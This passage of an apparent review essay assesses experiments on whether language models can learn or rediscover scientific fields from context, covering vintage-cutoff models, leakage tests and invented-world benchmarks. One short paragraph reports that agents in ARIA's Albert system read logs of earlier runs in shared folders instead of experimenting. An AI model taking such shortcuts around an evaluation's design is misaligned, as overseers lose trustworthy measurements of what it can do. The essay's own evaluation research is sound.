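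Levine and colleagues' best example is a problem called decode_shift. The prompt contains a function that encodes a message by moving every letter five places along the alphabet, so that *a* becomes *f* and *z* wraps round to *e*. The model has to write the function that decodes it. With the letters numbered 0 to 25, the encoding function adds 5 to each letter's number and takes the remainder after division by 26, so decoding requires subtracting 5 instead. talkie wrote a correct decoder by copying the encoding function and changing one plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions.

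The result may show understanding, since the model had to connect "decode" with undoing the shift and then change the right symbol. But the line it copied has three plus or minus signs, so a model that flipped one at random while copying would be right a third of the time, and talkie had 100 attempts. Levine and colleagues do not report how many attempts succeeded, which would help to distinguish understanding from a lucky copying error.

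Even on the more generous reading, only Python's notation was new to the model. People have used shift ciphers since ancient Rome, and a large collection of text from before 1931 has plenty about codes, remainders and inverse operations. Of the four levels of acquisition, talkie reached the lower end of applying, because it adapted an example to a slightly different case using concepts it already had. Nothing it wrote extended what was in the context, so the result is little evidence for or against Byrnes's prediction about linear algebra textbooks. The improvement with scale is encouraging, though larger models might only be getting better at copying and editing.

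Vintage models can still contain information from after their cutoff date, although Levine and colleagues describe them as "contamination-free by construction". They removed documents with telltale modern phrases from their own model's training data, but some modern text still got through. A 7-billion-parameter version could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list New Deal laws. The 13-billion-parameter talkie can also give some information about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. These leaks probably did not help with Python, since a model trained on much leaked code should have written better programs, but they would matter a great deal in a test on 1930s history or science.

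In April 2026 the team was training a model comparable to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and hoped to release it that summer. The team estimated that it could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. No larger talkie appears to have come out by early December 2026, and Underwood and colleagues were still testing the 13-billion-parameter version in September.

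### TypewriterLM and the test of its cutoff

Luo and colleagues also tried to keep modern material out of the conversational training for TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters and a cutoff of 1913. They based each example answer on a passage published before the cutoff. The answer could use only words from that passage, plus a short list of words such as "the" and "this", and any numbers also had to come from the passage. A program removed answers that broke these rules, with allowances for word endings and transcription errors.

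They made two training sets this way. For the small one, of 1,000 examples, Claude wrote questions to fit the answers, and people checked the questions for modern knowledge. For the large one, they trained TypewriterLM to write the questions and kept 287,860 pairs that another language model had judged coherent. Modern models therefore influenced which examples were kept but couldn't add words to the answers. The restriction did not hurt performance much. In direct comparisons on 376 prompts, the version trained on the small set won 46.5% of the time against GPT-1900, another vintage model, which had learned from answers that modern models wrote freely.

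This method handles style and leaked facts better than it handles reasoning. An answer made entirely from one passage's words can teach a model to respond to a question, but is less suited to teaching it to try an approach, find a mistake and start again. A model would need to do this to extend or rediscover a field.

Luo and colleagues tested the cutoff with 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025, collected from Wikipedia's timelines. They first measured each model's surprise at descriptions of the events. The total surprise is the sum of −log₂ of the probability the model assigns to each token, and dividing it by the description's length in bytes gives bits per byte. A 100-byte description with a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, for example, has a surprise of one bit per byte. For the vintage models, this figure began to rise near the cutoff and stayed higher for later events, while for Llama 3.1, a modern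 model, it stayed almost flat.

Their second measure was recall. They asked each model whether it knew about an event, what happened and in which year. They used the 1,744 questions that Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had answered correctly, and the same model graded the answers. The strict rule required the right year and some correct information that was not in the question. The lenient rule did not require the year. The table gives results for each model's conversational version where one exists. The last column comes from a separate test of easy school science questions, which Luo and colleagues gave to the versions without conversational training.

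| Model | Cutoff | Earlier events, strict | Earlier events, lenient | Later events, lenient | School science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsule (1.2 billion parameters) | 1875 | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 30.3% |
| GPT-1900 (3.3 billion) | 1900 | 5.6% | 13.5% | 0.2% | 36.7% |
| TypewriterLM, large training set (7.2 billion) | 1913 | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.6% | 43.3% |
| talkie (13 billion) | 1930 | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.9% | 55.8% |

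As Luo and colleagues point out, a model's failure to recall events after its cutoff is evidence of a clean corpus only if the model can recall earlier events. TypewriterLM recalled about 6% of the events before its cutoff under the strict rule, although its training text must discuss many of them at length. A later event that had slipped into a handful of documents would therefore almost never show up in such a test. The leaks were largest in the two models with the best recall.

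Two leaks of post-cutoff information in TypewriterLM, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, were traced to periodicals that the library had dated by the year each series began.

Recall also depends on whether a model has learned to answer questions. Conversational training raised talkie's score under the strict rule from 2.9% to 34.5%, though the etiquette manuals used in that training are unlikely to have taught it that much history. In Underwood and colleagues' probability test, however, the same training lowered its accuracy on knowledge and inference from 44% to 25%. A closed-book score therefore depends on the form of the test and the model's last stage of training, as well as on the knowledge stored in its weights.

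Surprise has a different weakness as a test, because it can show which records a model was trained on heavily but can't show that the corpus is free of text from after the cutoff. Liu (2026), in *Lüshi-1840*, trained a model with 983 million parameters on Chinese books written before 1840. Liu tested it on court annals compiled after the cutoff, which cover 1645 to 1911 year by year. Relative to a modern model, its surprise was 38% higher for events after 1840 than for events up to 1820. The rise was gradual and began before the nominal cutoff, because the court chronicles that made up much of the training text ended in 1820. Liu had also found books in the corpus that were apparently written after 1840, and none of the tests on the model revealed them.

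The early rise matters for tests of rediscovery. People write most about an event in the years after it, so a corpus with a strict cutoff has little text about the years just before it. Hassabis's proposed cutoff of 1911 would exclude most of the textbooks that explained special relativity. The model would have to work from a less complete account of recent physics than Einstein had.

### GPT-1900 and the puzzles of early quantum physics

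Michael Hla's GPT-1900, from a project called Machina Mirabilis, comes closer to a test of rediscovery. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, Hla's model card for one version, describes a model with 3.3 billion parameters trained on 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900, then on physics texts, then on example answers about physics. The last stage was reinforcement learning, which scores a model's answers and adjusts its weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The prompts presented evidence that nineteenth-century physics could not explain, from the photoelectric effect, the radiation of hot bodies and radioactive decay.

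The photoelectric effect shows what the task involves. Light shining on a metal can knock electrons out of it. A brighter beam of the same colour knocks out more electrons, but their maximum energy stays the same and changes only with the colour. If light were a continuous wave, a brighter beam should throw the electrons out with more energy. Einstein explained the observations in 1905 by supposing that light delivers its energy in packets of size hf, where f is the light's frequency and h is a constant. An electron that needs energy W to escape from the metal leaves with at most hf − W.

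A model that starts from nineteenth-century physics would have to see that the wave theory predicts the wrong result, identify the assumption that energy arrives continuously, and replace it with the idea that energy arrives in packets. According to the card, the model's task is to reason through why its physics fails. That covers the first two steps, which someone could complete without thinking of packets.

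The choice of evidence also helps the model. Physicists in 1900 had many odd measurements, and most turned out to have ordinary explanations. Someone who writes a prompt presenting the photoelectric effect as a contradiction has already picked out one of the few that would overturn the physics of the time. Benrimoh and colleagues warn of this "guiding hand" in their Einstein Test.

Reinforcement learning raises a more serious doubt, because the scores can carry later knowledge into the model. Suppose one answer suggests that bright light tires the surface of the metal and another that light strikes it in separate blows. A judge who knows modern physics, whether a person or a language model, will tend to prefer the second. After hundreds of rounds of such scores, the model may talk about packets of light without having read about them. The card describes the signal as "physics reasoning rewards"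 and doesn't specify who or what gave them, or whether they depended on reaching the accepted theory.

Reinforcement learning can strengthen only answers the model already produces occasionally. If GPT-1900 had proposed packets of energy once in a thousand attempts before any scoring, the model could already produce the idea and the training only made it more frequent. But if the judge gives partial credit, the model can also move by small steps to an answer it would never have produced at the start. Comparing the model's answers to the same prompts before and after this training would show which of these happened.

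The reported result is inconclusive. This version scored 0.58 on Hla's physics evaluation, but the model card doesn't give the scale, and a later version did better. Hla released the checkpoint where the score peaked during training. That is a sensible way to choose a model to release, but it biases the score upward as an estimate of the model's ability.

Later physics may also have reached the model through its training text. According to *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, another of Hla's model cards, the standard GPT-1900 base includes some data from after 1900, and the version with the 0.58 score appears to descend from that base. The answers date from 1900 to 1905, so even a few documents from the decade after 1900 could contain them. Hla has since built a second line of models from a cleaner base, with physics texts screened for anachronisms. The training of those models also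 ends with reinforcement learning, so the doubt about the scores remains despite the cleaner text.

The model's weak general ability is another reason for caution. On Luo and colleagues' easy school science questions, GPT-1900 scored 36.7% before any physics training, compared with about 25% for guessing. A model at that level seems more likely to have learned a few rewarded phrases in training than to have reasoned its way to quantum theory.

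A better version of the experiment would reward the model only on puzzles that physicists and chemists had solved before 1900, such as why metals gain weight when they burn, so that the judge would pass on no information missing from the corpus. The experimenter could then freeze the weights and present the photoelectric effect to the model for the first time.

### A moving Earth

De Bernardis (2026), in *Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models*, went further back and asked whether a model could conclude that the Earth moves without having read Copernicus. There is too little medieval text in English to train a model on, so De Bernardis combined a cutoff with a filter. De Bernardis first trained a 110-million-parameter model on 2,851 books from Project Gutenberg. Some of the books were fairly recent, but the training text excluded works on astronomy or science and passages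 that mentioned Copernicus, Galileo or the Earth's orbit. De Bernardis then trained a copy of the model further on astronomy from before Copernicus, including Ptolemy and Aristotle.

Both models completed each of 112 sentence openings 15 times, and Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled the results. A moving Earth appeared in 8.3% of completions from the model trained without any astronomy and 5.7% of those from the model trained with the old astronomy. Clear assertions that the Earth moves appeared in 4.2% and 3.3%, respectively. One completion included the statement "the whole earth moves on its axis, and revolves naturally about one center" in a passage that otherwise made no sense. About 94% of the completions were only partly coherent.

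De Bernardis concludes that the experiment neither shows that such a model could reason its way to a Sun-centred system nor rules it out. The mentions are weak evidence. More than four fifths of the first model's mentions were answers to direct questions. On openings about astronomy, such as why the planets sometimes seem to go backwards, the rate of mentions was 3.8%. "Earth" and "moves" are common words, and a small model will sometimes put them together by chance. The filter may also have missed passing remarks about the turning Earth in novels. Ptolemy discusses a rotating Earth to reject it, so the old astronomy texts may also have contained the idea.

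A more informative test would check whether the model can use the Earth's motion to explain why Mars sometimes seems to move backwards. This happens when the Earth overtakes Mars, much as a slower car seems to slide back when seen from a faster one. A model that gave this explanation without having read it would have taken a real step towards Copernicus's theory. De Bernardis's model was too small to keep to one line of thought for several sentences, so its failure is little evidence that larger models would fail too.

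De Bernardis also tried a cheaper method, training an existing model, Qwen2.5-7B, on the same old astronomy. The share of its completions that explained the sky in premodern terms rose from 35% to 65%, and the share that described a moving Earth or a central Sun fell from 21% to 3%. But the training mainly changed how the model wrote and did not remove its knowledge of modern astronomy. When asked to explain the Sun's yearly path through the zodiac, the model could still attribute it to the Earth's motion, in the prose of an old treatise.

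### Neighbouring cutoffs

Comparing talkie with its twin is difficult largely because one was trained on old books and the other on the modern web. Models from the same family with different cutoffs allow closer comparisons. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a study of models trained on Polish text from before 1918, describes two such families. The Ranke-4B models have 4 billion parameters each and cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. ChronoGPT has one version for each year from 1999 to 2024, and its developers built it for forecasting, so that a model could not have read about the events it was supposed to predict.

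For example, the versions of ChronoGPT whose training data ends in 2011 and 2013 fall on either side of the first demonstration of CRISPR as a programmable gene-editing tool. Both were trained on modern prose, and nearly all of their text is the same. An experimenter could describe the method to both models and compare how well they apply it, using the later model as the twin.

Liu has shown on a small scale that comparing models with neighbouring cutoffs can isolate the effect of particular records. Two models with 294 million parameters shared an architecture and a training procedure, but one also trained on later court records. The extra records cut relative surprise at events after 1840, compared with events up to 1820, from 33% to 16%. The two models began to diverge in the 1820s, when the added records start.

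This design would be much cleaner than comparing talkie with a model trained on web text, but it would test a smaller step, because two years of text add few new concepts and the earlier model has already been trained on the surrounding field. The largest of the yearly models that Luo and colleagues describe also has only 4 billion parameters. Even the later model might do so poorly on questions about a two-year-old discovery that it would hardly outperform the earlier one, leaving little gap for the context to close.

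## Tests on ordinary models with new, invented or disguised material

Filtered, unlearned and vintage models are all much weaker than the best commercial ones. To test the best models, researchers have to change the material instead of the model. They can use a finding too recent to be in the model's training data, an invented subject, or an old discovery with its names removed. This requires no training, but the model keeps all its other knowledge, so much of the "new" material may not be new to it.

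### Findings from after the cutoff

A model's stated knowledge cutoff is only a rough guide to what the model has read, so a result published a month after that date may not be safe test material. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) measured how well models predicted successive versions of the same documents, such as Wikipedia articles from different months. The version a model predicted best marked its effective cutoff for that kind of document. This often differed from the stated cutoff and could be much earlier, partly because new web crawls collect many old pages.

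A test with new findings still works if the model's effective cutoff is earlier than its stated one. But findings published after the stated cutoff can still reach the model and compromise the test. Developers sometimes use newer text when they train a model further after pretraining. A paper may circulate for months before its official publication. A model with a search tool can look the finding up, and restricting the search to pages created before the cutoff doesn't fully prevent this, because someone may have updated those pages since.

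Mishra and colleagues had the second of these problems. They tested models on papers submitted to ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference, and chose models whose stated cutoffs came before the submission deadline. They acknowledge that some of the papers may have been public before those cutoffs. For a smaller study with human judges, they switched to submissions for the 2026 conference.

Imposing a cutoff by instruction, for example by telling a current model to reason as if it were 1911, would take much less compute than pretraining a new model. *ExAnte* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models obey such instructions. It used events that a model could recall when asked directly, set an imagined date before each event, and counted how often knowledge from after that date appeared in the answers. In one task the model had to forecast a company's share price a year ahead, and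 a forecast within 3% of the true price counted as leakage. In another it had to give the exact date of an unforeseeable event, such as a disaster, that happened a week after the imagined date.

| Model | Share price, imagined date only | Share price, later knowledge forbidden | Event date, imagined date only | Event date, later knowledge forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87% | 7% | 67% | 38% |
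| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87% | 44% | 60% | 27% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 36% | 6% | 97% | 98% |

GPT-4o's fall to 7% came with much worse forecasts. Their average distance from professional analysts' forecasts rose from about 72 to 491 dollars. The model may have avoided the true price by giving a bad estimate rather than by reasoning without the true price. When the task was to list notable research papers published before a date, no prompt wording brought leakage below 38%.

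These models are old, and current ones may follow the instruction better. But Liu and colleagues could detect leakage only because it appeared as a recognisable price, date or title. If a model told to reason as if it were 1911 tries curved geometry first because its training data includes the later success of that approach, its derivation could still look sound, so an instruction can't replace a vintage model.

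Freezing the documents that a system reads is a stricter method, but it leaves the same gap. Mao (2026), in *Evidence-Based Scientific Question Discovery*, built a system that finds disagreements between papers and turns them into research questions. Its library covered the atmospheres of planets around other stars and included nothing published after 2020. The system produced ten questions, which a language model compared with 1,891 papers from 2021 to 2026. The model classified two questions as answered by the later papers, seven as partly addressed, and one as raised but not answered.

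One of the two answered questions was whether the planet HD 209458 b has as little water as a 2017 paper reported, or whether the method of analysis produced the low figure. Reanalyses in 2025 found a normal amount of water, so singling out the 2017 result as doubtful would have been useful in 2020.

However, the language model that wrote the questions and rated their importance was almost certainly trained on papers published after the library's 2020 cutoff. A human reviewer also classified the disagreements and edited the questions. One of the ten questions is whether observations by the James Webb Space Telescope have confirmed predictions made before its launch. The telescope was launched in December 2021, so nobody working only from the 2020 library could have worded the question that way. Mao also had no comparison set of ordinary questions about the same planets. So much was published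 about a few well-known planets that most sensible questions would probably have counted as at least partly addressed.

Even if none of its material had leaked into training, a test of this kind would rarely present a model with a new field. Mao's questions apply familiar concepts, such as water, clouds and wind, to particular planets. One of the recent papers that Mishra and colleagues used combines Hopfield networks, a type of memory from the 1980s, with nineteenth-century hyperbolic geometry. A field with its own concepts usually takes decades and many authors to develop, while the gap between a model's cutoff and its test is typically a year or two. Later material can be unseen and still belong to a familiar domain, as the study of forecasting models found for numbers.

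### Learning a language from one book

Some tests use subjects that are old but almost undocumented. Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea, has fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web. In *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book*, Tanzer, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) gave models a linguist's reference materials on Kalamang and asked for translations in both directions. They scored the translations with chrF, which measures from 0 to 100 how much a translation's short character sequences overlap with those of a correct translation.

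The best model scored 44.7 when translating into English and 45.8 when translating into Kalamang. A person who had studied the same materials scored 51.6 and 57.0. This is one of the few open-book tests that compare a model with a human learner.

A Kalamang grammar book contains both grammatical explanations and many Kalamang sentences with English translations. Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) tested the two separately in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?*. Almost all of the benefit came from the translated sentences. A small translation model trained on those sentences did about as well as a large model with the book in its context. But on tasks closer to grammar, such as judging whether a sentence is well formed, a summary of the language's grammatical features helped.

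So a model that translates well after reading a grammar has mostly learned from the examples, and may have made little use of the rules. The field-ablation design separates worked examples from a textbook for this reason, but the Kalamang result shows that the textbook has to be split further, since a linear algebra textbook contains hundreds of solved exercises. To find out whether a model had understood the explanations, experimenters would need one version of the textbook without these exercises and one with only the exercises.

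Translation may also benefit less from explanation than most tasks do. Anyone with a word list and some similar sentences can produce a rough translation, and chrF gives credit for each correct fragment. Misunderstanding what a vector space is would do more damage. Kalamang was new to the models, but the book describes it in terms such as "verb" and "plural", which they already knew from other grammars.

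### Expert-written contexts

Dou and colleagues designed CL-bench to resemble real work while using material that no model had been trained on. Experts invented some of the content, altered real content such as scientific definitions, and took the rest from very recent or specialised sources. They wrote 500 contexts, averaging about 10,000 tokens, with 1,899 tasks. GPT-5.1, one of the ten models tested, checked every answer, including its own, against a list of about 17 yes-or-no requirements. An answer had to meet all of them to pass. Two other models tried as checkers agreed with GPT-5.1 more than 90% of the time.

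GPT-5.1 also scored best, solving 23.7% of the tasks, and the average was 17.2%. Dou and colleagues conclude that current models are poor at learning from context. But a model passes a task only if it meets every requirement, so one with an independent 95% chance of meeting each of 17 requirements would pass only about 42% of the time.

In *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.1 met 76% of the individual requirements but passed 22.6% of the tasks. Zhong and colleagues found that about 55% of the requirements test whether an answer follows a local rule about form, procedure or checking, while 23% test what the answer says. The rest were unclear. One local rule might be that a log must contain an exact warning phrase whenever an event number is missing. A model that spots the missing number but words the warning differently fails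 that requirement.

GPT-5.1 failed 281 tasks by a single requirement, and three quarters of those requirements concerned local rules. These tasks are less than a fifth of the failures, so Zhong and colleagues go too far in calling most failures near-misses. Their distinction between local rules and subject matter is also imprecise, because the procedural rules of an invented game or legal code are part of the subject. Still, a model can do badly on this benchmark despite understanding most of what it read.

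They also had the model write down every local rule it could find in the context before answering, then check and correct its draft against that list. This raised GPT-5.1's score from 22.6% to 28.1% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 16.1% to 22.3%. Twelve other methods, including several ways of searching the context and checking answers, had gained less than one point. The models could extract the information from the context when told to, but often didn't unprompted.

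Dou and colleagues take the low scores in their hardest category, finding patterns in data or working inside a simulation, as a sign that induction is harder than applying stated rules. The breakdown supports this only in part, because the models did relatively well at finding laws in tables of clean experimental measurements. GPT-5.1 solved 31.1% of these tasks, well above its overall score, and Claude Opus 4.5 solved 26.9%. The category's average was low because of observational records, where GPT-5.1 scored 16.8%, and simulations, where most models scored below 11%.

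A companion benchmark, CL-bench Life, uses messy records from everyday life, such as activity logs. BestHub's *Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Your Daily Life?* reports that the newer GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 22.2%, and that twelve models averaged 14.5%. These scores reflect how well models handle messy records more than how well they learn new concepts.

### Worlds with different physics

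Tests that use invented physics can come closer to rediscovery, because the experimenter can describe what happens and withhold the laws. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* describes three invented worlds. In one, force equals mass times velocity (F = mv) instead of mass times acceleration. Another follows Aristotle's mechanics. The third, Decay World, has its own laws in four areas of physics.

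A model first reads 10 to 12 descriptions of events in everyday language, without modern physics terms, and proposes rules that explain them. It then rewrites the rules so that someone else could apply them. Next, it uses them to make numerical predictions about new situations, and then it reviews its own work for mistakes. Each stage runs in a fresh session that receives only the text from earlier stages. Two language models judge the results, and a person decides when they disagree widely. A run passes only if it succeeds at each of the first three stages. In the first two worlds, it must also meet a separate standard for the structure of the theory.

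Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro together passed 6 of 15 runs in each of the F = mv and Aristotle worlds, and none of 15 in Decay World. There, they almost always predicted correctly whether a quantity would rise or fall, but often got the size of the change wrong because they reverted to real physics.

The F = mv world can illustrate this kind of mistake. Suppose a constant force F pushes a body of mass m for a time t. The body moves at a constant velocity F/m and travels a distance Ft/m, so doubling the time doubles the distance. In real physics, a body starting from rest travels Ft²/(2m), so doubling the time quadruples the distance. A model that slips back to real physics would correctly predict a longer distance but give the ratio as four instead of two.

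The models were also poor at noticing their mistakes. In at least two thirds of the runs that contained an error, the model reported none when it reviewed its own work.

These failures are hard to apply to field ablation, because an ordinary model has to keep suppressing physics it learned thoroughly in training, while a model with no mechanics in its weights would have nothing to suppress. The result for Aristotle's world supports this reading. Aristotle's mechanics was certainly in the models' training data, so they did not lack the concepts, yet they passed no more often than in the F = mv world. The test seems to measure how well a model keeps to unfamiliar rules at least as much as whether it can learn them.

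The passes are ambiguous too. A small bead pulled through thick syrup moves at a speed proportional to the force, and physics textbooks cover this case at length. A model that recognised the similarity could handle the F = mv world by reusing the textbook equation, with mass in place of the drag constant.

### Discovering rules by experiment

In those tests the experimenter chooses all the observations, but ARIA, a British government research funder, had models choose their own. ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) describes Albert, a system in which several copies of a language model take different roles. One explores, another proposes hypotheses and experiments, a third chooses which experiments to run, and a fourth carries them out with three to six simulated instruments. They work for up to 24 hours and then submit a theory. ARIA tested the system in five invented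 worlds, based on chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causal relationships, each with about five hidden rules that differ from those on Earth.

In the chemistry world, GPT-5.5 found all five rules, while Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. In the causal world, Gemini found every rule and GPT-5.5 missed one. Neither found more than three of the five rules in ecology, genetics or physics, and some of those rules were not found by any model. GPT-5.5 therefore found at most about 18 of the roughly 25 rules. ARIA's chart of models by release date shows a large improvement over the preceding six months.

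ARIA scored models generously. It ran each model three times in each world and counted only the best run. A model with a 30% chance of finding every rule in a single run would find them all in at least one of three runs about 66% of the time. ARIA also did not deduct anything for false rules, so a theory that listed many guesses could score as well as one that listed only true rules, even though someone would still have to work out which guesses were correct.

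ARIA keeps the details of the worlds secret so that they don't enter future training data, but this means outsiders can't judge how far the hidden rules differ from familiar ones. ARIA also worries that if language models helped generate such worlds, the worlds might suit language models unusually well.

In early runs, some agents found the logs of previous attempts in shared folders and tried to read them instead of experimenting. This was reasonable, since old logs are good evidence about how a world works, but it meant that the runs were no longer independent. ARIA then isolated each run and restricted its memory. Any field-ablation experiment that gives a model tools would need the same precaution, because the model could learn the removed discipline from a leftover file.

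ARC-AGI-3 also tests learning by experiment, using small invented games without instructions. Results on it show how quickly such scores go out of date. At the launch in March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* that people could solve every game and that the best models scored under 1%.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes how two later models failed. Opus 4.7 tended to settle on a confident but wrong theory, such as mistaking part of one game for a timer. GPT-5.5 was more likely to mention the right idea but less likely to act on it. In a game based on reflection, it identified the mirror effect but then kept suggesting the game might be like Tetris, Frogger, Pong or the Tower of Hanoi.

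By November 2026, models had learned to play most of the games. Zvi Mowshowitz reports 79% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026), and quotes ARC Prize's figure of 70.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Developers may have trained these models on similar games in the meantime, which would make the games less novel. Even so, scores rose so much in eight months that the low scores of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 on other invented material are weak evidence of what the strongest models can do now.

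GPT-5.5's list of old games also suggests that models approach an invented game as GPT-5.5 did, by comparing it with games they know. Experienced human players do the same, and it works well for most games. A high score on ARC-AGI-3 therefore shows that a model can quickly work out which familiar ideas apply and how they combine, but not what it would do if it had never encountered the idea of a reflection.

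### Known discoveries in disguise

Real discoveries have a depth that invented rules lack, and historians have recorded how hard they were to make. However, a model's training data already includes accounts of them. Mishra and colleagues designed AInstein to disguise landmark discoveries, but their full study instead uses 1,214 papers accepted at ICLR 2025, so it relies on the papers being recent as well as disguised.

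A language model rewrote each paper's abstract as a problem statement that omitted the solution. Another model proposed a solution without searching the web. Two critics, one of them a different model, sent the proposal back for revision until both accepted it. A judge model then decided whether the proposal solved the problem and whether it matched the published approach.

The best model, GPT-OSS-120B, solved 70% to 74% of the problems in the main comparison but matched the published approach on only 17% to 19%. Mishra and colleagues take this as evidence of real problem-solving, since a model that recited the papers would have matched them more often. In a blind comparison on the 2026 papers, experts who had a preference said the models' proposals solved the stated problem better than the published ones 73.5% of the time. But the experts agreed with each other only slightly on that question,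 and nobody built any of the proposals to see whether they worked.

Low agreement with the published papers is evidence against simple recall, but it doesn't show that the models formed new concepts. One problem, for example, was to speed up AI agents that carry out their steps one after another. The published solution borrows speculative execution from processor design, where a processor guesses which instruction will come next, starts on it early, and discards the work if the guess was wrong. Both models tested on this problem proposed more routine improvements, such as storing earlier results for reuse.

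The models had surely read about speculative execution, so both halves of the idea were in their weights, but the models didn't connect them. If a field-ablated model fails to extend a textbook, an ordinary model with the whole field in its weights may fail at the same step. The twin's score on the same task would show whether the missing field caused the failure.

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) directly tests how much the names matter. The 20-billion-parameter model saw two competing explanations and had to pick the one that reinterprets the existing theory, keeping its predictions with less structure. One pair was Einstein's relativity and Lorentz's earlier theory. Both give the same prediction for a moving clock, but Lorentz's also assumes an aether that no experiment can detect.

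The test used three historical episodes and two that the experimenters constructed. The model saw each pair of theories in three conditions: with the real names, with every name replaced, and with every name replaced and the figures on how well each theory fits the data removed. It judged each episode twelve times in each condition, and guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Episode | Real names | Names replaced | Names replaced, no fit figures |
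|---|---|---|---|
| Dark energy or grey dust | 67% | 42% | 50% |
| Relativity or Lorentz's aether | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals or twinned crystals | 100% | 50% | 42% |
| Two constructed episodes | 83% | 25% | 38% |
| All 60 trials | 87% | 48% | 53% |

Accuracy fell from 87% to about chance when the names were removed. The paper concludes that the model behaves as if it were recalling the answer rather than judging the theories, but limits this conclusion to these five episodes.

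Relativity remained recognisable under the disguise because of its algebra. Both theories contain the factor 1/√(1 − v²), where v is the speed as a fraction of the speed of light. At v = 0.6 this is 1/√0.64 = 1.25, so a moving clock takes 1.25 seconds to tick off one second. Almost no other subject uses this expression so prominently, and a model trained on any physics will recognise it whatever letters are used. Replacing the formula as well would change the theory. The most mathematical discoveries are therefore the hardest to disguise, though they are also the most attractive for testing automated research.

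The results on the constructed episodes make the conclusion about recall less secure. The model can't have read the history of these episodes, but its accuracy on them fell from 83% to 25%, a larger drop than on either of the historical episodes where accuracy fell, so something other than recall must explain at least that drop. Meaningful names indicate what a quantity is and how it should behave, and a person would also find it harder to judge a theory about "zarn" and "plit" than one about dust and light. The evidence is also weaker than the number of trials suggests, because twelve judgements of one episode are not twelve independent tests. The experiment used a single small model, and a stronger one might both judge better and recognise more of the disguised episodes.

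A light disguise therefore leaves the discovery recognisable, while a heavy one makes the problem harder to understand for reasons unrelated to the discovery. Removing the discovery from pretraining avoids both faults, because the experimenter can then present it in plain language with its ordinary names.

### The size of an invented subject

Tests on ordinary models cost less than pretraining, but good invented material is expensive too. Experts spent about 20 hours on each of CL-bench's 500 contexts, or about 10,000 hours in total. At an assumed $50 an hour, that comes to about $500,000, slightly more than the computing contract under which O'Brien and colleagues pretrained their filtered models. The contexts can be used to test any model, including future ones until the text leaks into training data, while the filtered models will become outdated.

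Despite all that work, the subjects are still small. A CL-bench context is about 10,000 tokens long, and a university textbook might be twenty times that. Albert's worlds have about five rules each. In linear algebra, a student has to understand vectors to understand linear maps, and linear maps to understand eigenvectors, and spends months practising one layer before the next. Byrnes's prediction concerns concepts that build on each other like this, and a subject with five rules can contain few of them.

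The closest existing evidence is probably the part of CL-bench that uses invented mathematical formalisms. Most of the ten models solved fewer than 15% of those tasks, while all of them solved more than 29% of the tasks that involve applying invented regulations. Dou and colleagues suggest that the structure of the knowledge explains such differences, and mathematics does depend more on chains of definitions than regulations do. The result fits Byrnes's view, but the mathematical tasks may simply have been harder, and stronger models have appeared since.

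Familiar parts are also a problem for ablation, but the experimenter chooses which ones to leave in the training data and can repeat the experiment with fewer. When a commercial model is tested on an invented subject, nobody can list the ideas in its training data that resemble the subject's rules.

Studies of invented subjects also have no twin model, so they can't calculate a recovery fraction. Researchers could make a twin by training a copy of an open model on a large body of text about the invented subject, including explanations, exercises and discussions. They would then give both versions the same short textbook and compare them. If the original with the textbook did as well as the trained copy, that would count against the view that real understanding has to be in the weights. This needs no new pretraining, and researchers could use a far stronger model than any they have so far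 trained on filtered data. The test would still cover only a small subject built from ideas that the original model may already have.

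## How the removed field leaks back in

Ablation lets an experimenter choose which ideas a model starts with only to the extent that the removal works. Some text on the removed field will get past any filter. Knowledge of the field can also enter through the software that prepares the text, training after pretraining, and the test itself.

### What a 99% filter leaves behind

Suppose a training corpus has 500 billion tokens, of which 0.5%, or 2.5 billion, are linear algebra. A filter that removes 99% of the field leaves 25 million tokens, equivalent to about 167 textbooks of 150,000 tokens each. In the open-book test, the experimenter would then give one textbook to a model that had already trained on the equivalent of 167. To leave less than one textbook's worth of text, the filter would have to remove more than 99.994% of the field.

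The same filter also removes text it should keep. If it removes 1% of the text outside the field, it deletes about 5 billion tokens, twice as many as the field contains.

Catching 99% is optimistic for some subjects. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal used a simple classifier that reads the first 512 tokens of each document. By adjusting its threshold, they could reduce Chinese text to 1% of its normal amount and Rust to 3%, but astronomy only to 10%. Chinese has its own script and Rust its own syntax, while much writing on astronomy uses ordinary words. In the illustration above, keeping 10% would leave 250 million tokens.

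Document filters work least well when the field appears in most documents. In the chess data, games without a check supply only 5.8% of the tokens. Suppose a filter catches 99% of the games that contain a check, and the experimenter replaces them with new games passed through the same filter. By Marosi and Antal's formula, replies to check are still about 15% as common as before (0.01/(0.058 + 0.942 × 0.01)). A filter's catch rate can therefore be a poor guide to how much of the field remains in the finished corpus.

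### Wrong dates and later additions

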